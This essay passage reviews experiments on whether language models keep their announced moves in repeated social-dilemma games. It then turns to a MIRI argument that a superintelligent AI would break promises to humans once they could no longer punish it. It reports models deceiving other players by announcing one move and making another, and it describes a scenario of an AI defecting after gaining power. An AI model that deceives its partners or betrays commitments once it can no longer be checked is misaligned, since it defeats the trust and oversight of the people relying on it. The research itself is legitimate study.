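In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models choose their own announcements. Groups of five models played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them.

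Models broke their announcements much more often in some games than in others. In groups of identical models, the rate ranged from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude's 0% came in a game where the player making the least effort determines everyone's reward, so there is little to gain from surprising the others. Where models broke their announcements most often, they had already described the deviation in their private plans in over 90% of cases. These written plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

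In all ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 almost always announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, and it earned 2 points per round. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements just as often, but it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 points.

With experience, the models broke fewer of their announcements in some games. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% in later rounds. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke at least 97% of their announcements at first and at most 10% later. But in a game where somebody has to volunteer for an unpleasant task, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements at first and over 30% later.

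Agents can keep their word more often without cooperating more. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude among four GPT-5.2 players, nearly everyone in the first round announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still defected by ordering the expensive dish, but they announced it truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 points each.

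Llama 4 Maverick did much worse among other models. As the only Llama in a group with four Claudes, it averaged 0.02 points, while each Claude averaged 2.62. If the Claudes always ordered the expensive dish, these scores imply that Llama ordered the cheap one about 52% of the time. With four GPT-5.2 players, Llama averaged 0.82, which implies 31% under the same assumption. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as non-binding. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted because Llama kept cooperating with players that had already broken their word.

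The apology experiment also included messages that didn't match later moves. Ufeoshi and colleagues quote a case in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while the other player cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have misunderstood the game rather than intended to deceive. Gemini and GPT-5.5 kept to similar proposals in the quoted examples, but the examples were selected, so they don't show how often each model kept to its proposals.

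### Rewards for moral conduct

Developers can also train a model to play differently. Tewolde and colleagues mention 2025 work by Tennant and colleagues, who fine-tuned models towards moral decision making. A calculation with the standard payoffs shows that the effect of such training depends on what it rewards.

If a model's reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating raises that reward by 1 whatever the partner does. A model that learns this perfectly will always cooperate, so a defector can score 3 points against it in every round.

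Suppose instead that the model keeps its own points but loses 2 whenever it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. After the partner has cooperated, the model then gets this reward:

| | Partner cooperates again | Partner now defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Model defects** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Cooperating is better in both columns. After the partner has defected, there is no penalty, so defecting is better in the current round. A model trained on single rounds with this reward would learn to copy its partner's previous move, even in a known final round. This is MacIntosh's solution in a new form, since training gives the model a preference that makes returning cooperation worthwhile.

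Tewolde and colleagues object that such training depends on developers and users who want to apply it. Competition can also work against it. In their single games, GPT-4o cooperated most but scored only 0.72, and it nearly disappeared as higher-scoring models spread. Models that cooperate with everyone face this problem, but a model trained to reciprocate would lose much less to defectors in a repeated game. In a single game, it would still need some way to recognize partners.

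### Bargains between humans and AIs

The experiments concern promises between models in small games. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider a much larger bargain in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans could shut down a young AI that doesn't care about them, but they let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to use a large share of its resources for their benefit. This is the farmers' game with humans in Row's position, because they have to help first and can't punish the AI afterwards if it breaks its promise.

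The MIRI researchers think the AI would break the promise because a superintelligence would gain nothing by rewarding help it had already received, and it probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake. In their account, people feel bound by promises because a good reputation helped their ancestors, and evolution could more easily give them a dislike of cheating than the ability to calculate when cheating would hurt their reputation. Training an AI is a different process, so it is unlikely to produce the same feeling. Human honour is also unreliable when one side is much stronger. European colonists, for example, broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

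The MIRI researchers argue that even if the AI could bind itself, humans still couldn't tell a real commitment from a false or mistaken one. They compare this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't inspect the car should buy it only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But that chance can change, because salesmen who notice that a buyer can't tell whether a car works will bring out the broken ones. An AI might likewise keep its promises only to partners who can detect a promise-breaker.

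Such an AI would resemble Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with partners that would otherwise have defected. Humans desperate enough to release any AI would be unconditional cooperators, so the AI would have no reason to give them anything in return.

The strongest case for making bargains anyway depends on verifying that promises will be kept, and the MIRI researchers accept that case in principle. They cite the proof that two FairBots cooperate, to which MIRI contributed, as evidence that past promises can affect later actions if each side can read the other well enough. The dispute is therefore about how much humans can learn about the AI. Humans may not need certainty, since Row in the farmers' game should help if the chance of betrayal is below 1/2. But they would have to estimate the chance that the superintelligence will betray them when they can examine only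 the young AI.

Repeated dealings give an AI a reason to keep its word as long as humans will probably still be able to respond if it doesn't. The models in CoopEval cooperated much more in repeated games than in single ones. This supports making limited bargains with present-day AIs, and the MIRI researchers agree that weaker AIs may keep them. Repetition doesn't help with a payment due only after humans have lost power, because that amounts to a last round. Gemini 3 Pro's play shows that a model can cooperate for nine rounds and still defect in the tenth.

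Present-day training can produce cooperation that doesn't depend on future rewards. The Claude models in Affonso's study often cooperated in the last round, when nobody could punish them. This gives some support to those who hope to rely on trained character, but the models had promised nothing, the stakes were only points, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke many of its own announcements in other games.

The MIRI researchers expect trained honour to fail as an AI becomes much more capable. They compare its earlier promises to those of a four-year-old, which few adults feel obliged to keep. The experiments can't test this prediction, but the changes between model versions show that a developer can't assume a disposition will survive further training. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models but rose among Google's, so greater capability did not consistently make models less cooperative.
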